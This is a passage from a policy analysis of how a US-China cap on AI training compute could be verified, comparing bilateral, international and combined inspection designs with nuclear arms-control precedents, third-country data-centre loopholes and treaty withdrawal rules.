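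The best argument for this design is that if only two countries are under inspection, a company from either can move its work to rented chips in a third. An agency with members around the world could follow the work across borders. It would also inform governments that cannot monitor American or Chinese laboratories themselves.

An agency would also need to offer members something in return for inspection. In the 1960s the United States used its control over reactor fuel to push buyers into accepting IAEA inspectors. The few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could do the same by selling only to data centres that admitted inspectors. This would work with many buyers but perhaps not with China, which would lose nothing by refusing inspectors if it expected no chips. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older American chips and would accept its getting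 none, though he conceded that "China makes chips too".

The chief objection is that the United States would not join, at least under its present government. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's call for cooperation on safety. China says that the United Nations should have a central role, and Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But China gives up little by supporting a UN body while the United States refuses one, so its support is weak evidence that it would open its own data centres to inspection.

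Another difficulty is that international rules take a long time to negotiate. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules eight years after Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency. If the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months for eight years, it would grow about 65,000-fold (2^16). Growth that fast may well stop sooner, but a compute cap written at the start of such a negotiation would still be useless by the end.

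The agency would therefore need the power to change the cap for all members at once. The IAEA lacked that power when its Board tightened the exemption for countries with little nuclear material, and some countries still had the old exemption nineteen years later. Governments would find it hard to grant this power, because a majority could then tighten the cap on the two countries that train most of the large models. Those two would probably demand a veto, which would bring their disputes into the agency.

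### National or regional inspectors with an international check

In a combined design, each government or region inspects the companies on its own territory and sends the accounts to an international body, which rechecks some of them. Governments already have legal power over their companies, and company secrets would mostly stay with officials who answer to domestic courts. The international body could be small, so it would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a full inspectorate.

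A government that wants its companies to win has a reason to pass them when it inspects them. Euratom, whose officials work for many states, and ABACC, whose inspectors check the other country's plants, reduce the risk of lenient inspections. A purely national AI inspectorate has neither protection. If the United States and China copied ABACC and exchanged inspectors, each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, which national inspection avoids.

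How much the international check is worth depends on what it samples. Suppose a country has 2 million H100s. Its inspectorate files one record a month for every block of 1,000 chips, so it files 6,000 records in three months. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32 blocks for those three months, and the government would have to falsify 96 records to hide it. If the international body picks 200 records at random and can tell a false one when it looks, the chance that it picks at least one is

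1 − (1 − 96 ÷ 6,000)^200 ≈ 96 per cent

Using more chips for a shorter time would not help the cheater much, because the run would still appear in about as many records. But if the inspectorate filed one record for each training job instead, and the international body again checked one record in thirty, the forbidden run would be a single record with a one-in-thirty chance of being checked. An agreement that relies on national inspectors should therefore require records by block of chips and let the international body choose its sample after the records are final. Even then, the sample covers only the chips the government has declared.

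The European Commission, the European Union's executive, could become a regional inspectorate of this kind. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents, ask for access to a model and its source code, appoint outside experts and fine companies that refuse. These powers apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so the Commission can examine American and Chinese products.

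The Commission also has experience of working under an international check, since Euratom's inspectors are Commission staff. It answers to 27 governments, which do not include the United States or China. It might be the closest existing body to a neutral inspectorate for a rule that requires safety tests before release.

The EU AI Act would be much less useful for a cap on training. It sets duties for models that companies sell or release in Europe. It does not forbid large training runs, and it excludes military uses and models developed only for research. A Chinese or American company that kept its model out of Europe, or used it only internally, could avoid the Commission's oversight. The Commission evaluates models, and searching for undeclared chips would require different staff and a new law.

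Before an international body could rely on the Commission, the Commission would still have to check compliance with the treaty's rule as well as European law, and it would need clear authority to pass on evidence that companies gave it in confidence. The United States would also have to accept European findings about American companies. Trump's opposition to foreign rules for AI suggests that he would treat such findings as interference.

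### A third state with data centres for both sides

Suppose the United States and China agree that none of their companies may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A third state has a data centre with 40,000 H100s and rents half to an American company and half to a Chinese one.

The American company trains a model at home with 6 × 10^25 operations, well under the cap. It then copies the weights to the third state and continues training there with another 6 × 10^25 operations. On 20,000 chips, with the same assumptions as before about their speed, the second stage takes

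6 × 10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days

The finished model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither data centre has exceeded the cap. The company doesn't need a fast connection between the two sites because it only has to send one large file. Inspectors who see only one site would find nothing wrong. To catch the breach, someone must have the records from both sites and know that the second run started from the first model.

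| | US-China inspection | International agency | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the third state's data centre | American and Chinese officers, if the host agrees | The agency's inspectors, if the host is a member | The host's or region's inspectors, with agency staff at some visits |
| Who sees secrets | The rival government, which could make most use of them | Agency staff from many countries | Mainly the host's inspectors; the agency sees accounts and samples |
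| Who judges | Washington and Beijing, each for itself | A board of member governments | The same board, relying partly on the host's evidence |
| What third states learn | Only what both powers agree to publish | Whether each member complied, without the data | The same, and the host knows its own site in detail |
| What happens if the two fall out | Visits probably stop everywhere | Either power may shut its own sites, but the host can go on admitting inspectors | The host can keep inspecting, but the accounts from both powers may stop |

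The INF Treaty is a precedent for the first column. It covered missile bases in other countries, so in December 1987 Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed to admit American ones. Those countries were allies of the power whose missiles they hosted, and they wanted the missiles gone. A state that earns money from data centres might not want foreign officers questioning its customers.

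Two-state inspection also leaves a larger gap, because the cap would bind American and Chinese companies but not the host country's own. A local company could legally rent the same 40,000 chips, train a model above the cap in about ten weeks and sell it abroad. The United States and China could press the host to join the cap, but that would mean negotiating a wider treaty.

An international agency does best in this scenario because it would receive the records from both sites, but only if the United States and China let it operate within their borders. Otherwise, it would see only the second stage of the American company's training. The combined design has a similar weakness, because it depends on the American inspectorate honestly reporting that an American company had sent a half-trained model abroad.

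The United States is trying to deal with the third state by other means. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the November rules address Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, and they come with closer scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, fewer companies would be in this situation, but an American company could still rent from a foreign owner, and a Chinese company could rent a data centre full of Chinese chips.

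Export controls give the US government some information about foreign data centres, because sellers and cloud companies must check who their customers are. But China cannot see that information and has no reason to trust it. An agreement would have to replace some of this one-sided monitoring with evidence that both governments could use.

### Whether to start with two states

A two-state agreement can lead to a wider one. The American nuclear supply agreements prepared the way for IAEA inspection of the buyers, and the joint system that Argentina and Brazil announced in 1990 led to an agreement with the IAEA thirteen months later. In each case the IAEA could take over something from the smaller arrangement, such as an inventory or a trained staff.

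Other bilateral projects did not lead to international verification, or hindered it. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles for decades without giving any other government a role in judging the results. Their 2000 plutonium agreement drew attention away from the Trilateral Initiative, which would have involved the IAEA. Two powers that have learned to manage their relationship may see no reason to include others, and other governments may refuse a cap they did not help write.

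The difference seems to be what the founders wanted. Argentina and Brazil needed outsiders to believe them, and Washington in the 1960s wanted other suppliers to follow the same rules. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly needed to convince each other. An AI cap is more like the first two cases, because a third state can undo it by renting out chips. That gives Washington and Beijing a selfish reason, absent with missiles, to include other states.

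One problem is new. The IAEA already existed when the United States began to transfer its inspections, but no AI agency is waiting to receive them. The two governments could prepare for one by writing three things into their first agreement:

- technical standards and record formats that other countries can adopt;
- a right for other states to join, with a date by which the parties will discuss an international inspectorate;
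- publication of yearly totals, so that outsiders can see some of the evidence.

The institutions could then follow in the order they become practical. The incident channel comes first because both governments have already agreed to it. They could then exchange lists of their largest data centres, which requires no new technology, and later arrange trial visits to a few commercial sites, much like the joint experiment at the American and Soviet nuclear test sites in 1988.

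International inspectors might start in countries other than the United States and China, just as the IAEA first took over inspections of small reactors in friendly countries. A commercial data centre in one of these countries is easier to open to inspectors than an American or Chinese one that armed forces also use. Neither power would have to admit foreign inspectors at home, and both would benefit from knowing what the other's companies did abroad.

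The danger is that inspections would stop with the host states, much as the nuclear powers still choose which of their plants the IAEA may inspect. An AI agency that began with host states could end up policing every country except the two with the most powerful models. Such an agency might still be worth having, but the host states would notice the inequality at once and would be right to ask for a date by which it would end.

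### Leaving an agreement

New START and the NPT both let a member withdraw on three months' notice, but the same notice period would give less protection in an AI agreement. A country with a million H100s, if it could keep them all working on one training run, could perform 10^26 operations in about three days and 10^27 in about a month. It could therefore have a forbidden model within weeks of its obligations ending, and other countries would get little warning beyond the notice period.

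A longer notice period, such as a year, would give other states time to respond. It would also make governments more reluctant to join, since each would fear being bound while a rival cheated. The rules that apply during the notice period may matter more than its length. Inspections should continue and monitoring devices should stay on until the last day, so that a state could not use the time to start prohibited work early. An AI treaty should also require a state that cancels its notice to begin a new full notice period if it later decides to leave. This would prevent a state from leaving on one day's notice, as North Korea claimed to do in 2003.

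A state can also stop cooperating without leaving a treaty. New START had no provision for suspension, and Russia suspended it anyway. Drafters could count a refusal to admit inspectors for, say, 30 days as notice of withdrawal. That would stop a government from benefiting from the limits on its rival while hiding its own work, but it would also end the treaty over a dispute that might have passed. If the NPT had such a rule, the IAEA would by now have lost its legal claim to return to Iran's bombed plants.

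The effect of a state's withdrawal also depends on who was inspecting. If American and Chinese officers had been visiting each other's data centres, each government would keep what its officers had learned, including the locations, which might be most useful to it when relations were at their worst. If an international agency held the records, a withdrawing state could not take them back. The agency could also go on applying the same rules in the third state, because that state would have its own agreement with the agency, which need not end when one of the two powers left.

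Flexible limits can prevent some withdrawals from a treaty. The London naval treaty of 1930 let a member exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened it. The member had to tell the others how much more it needed, and they could then raise their own limits in proportion. An AI treaty could similarly let the United States and China raise the cap together if a company in a third state exceeded it. They would need evidence about that company that both believed, and a claim from either country's intelligence service would not be enough.
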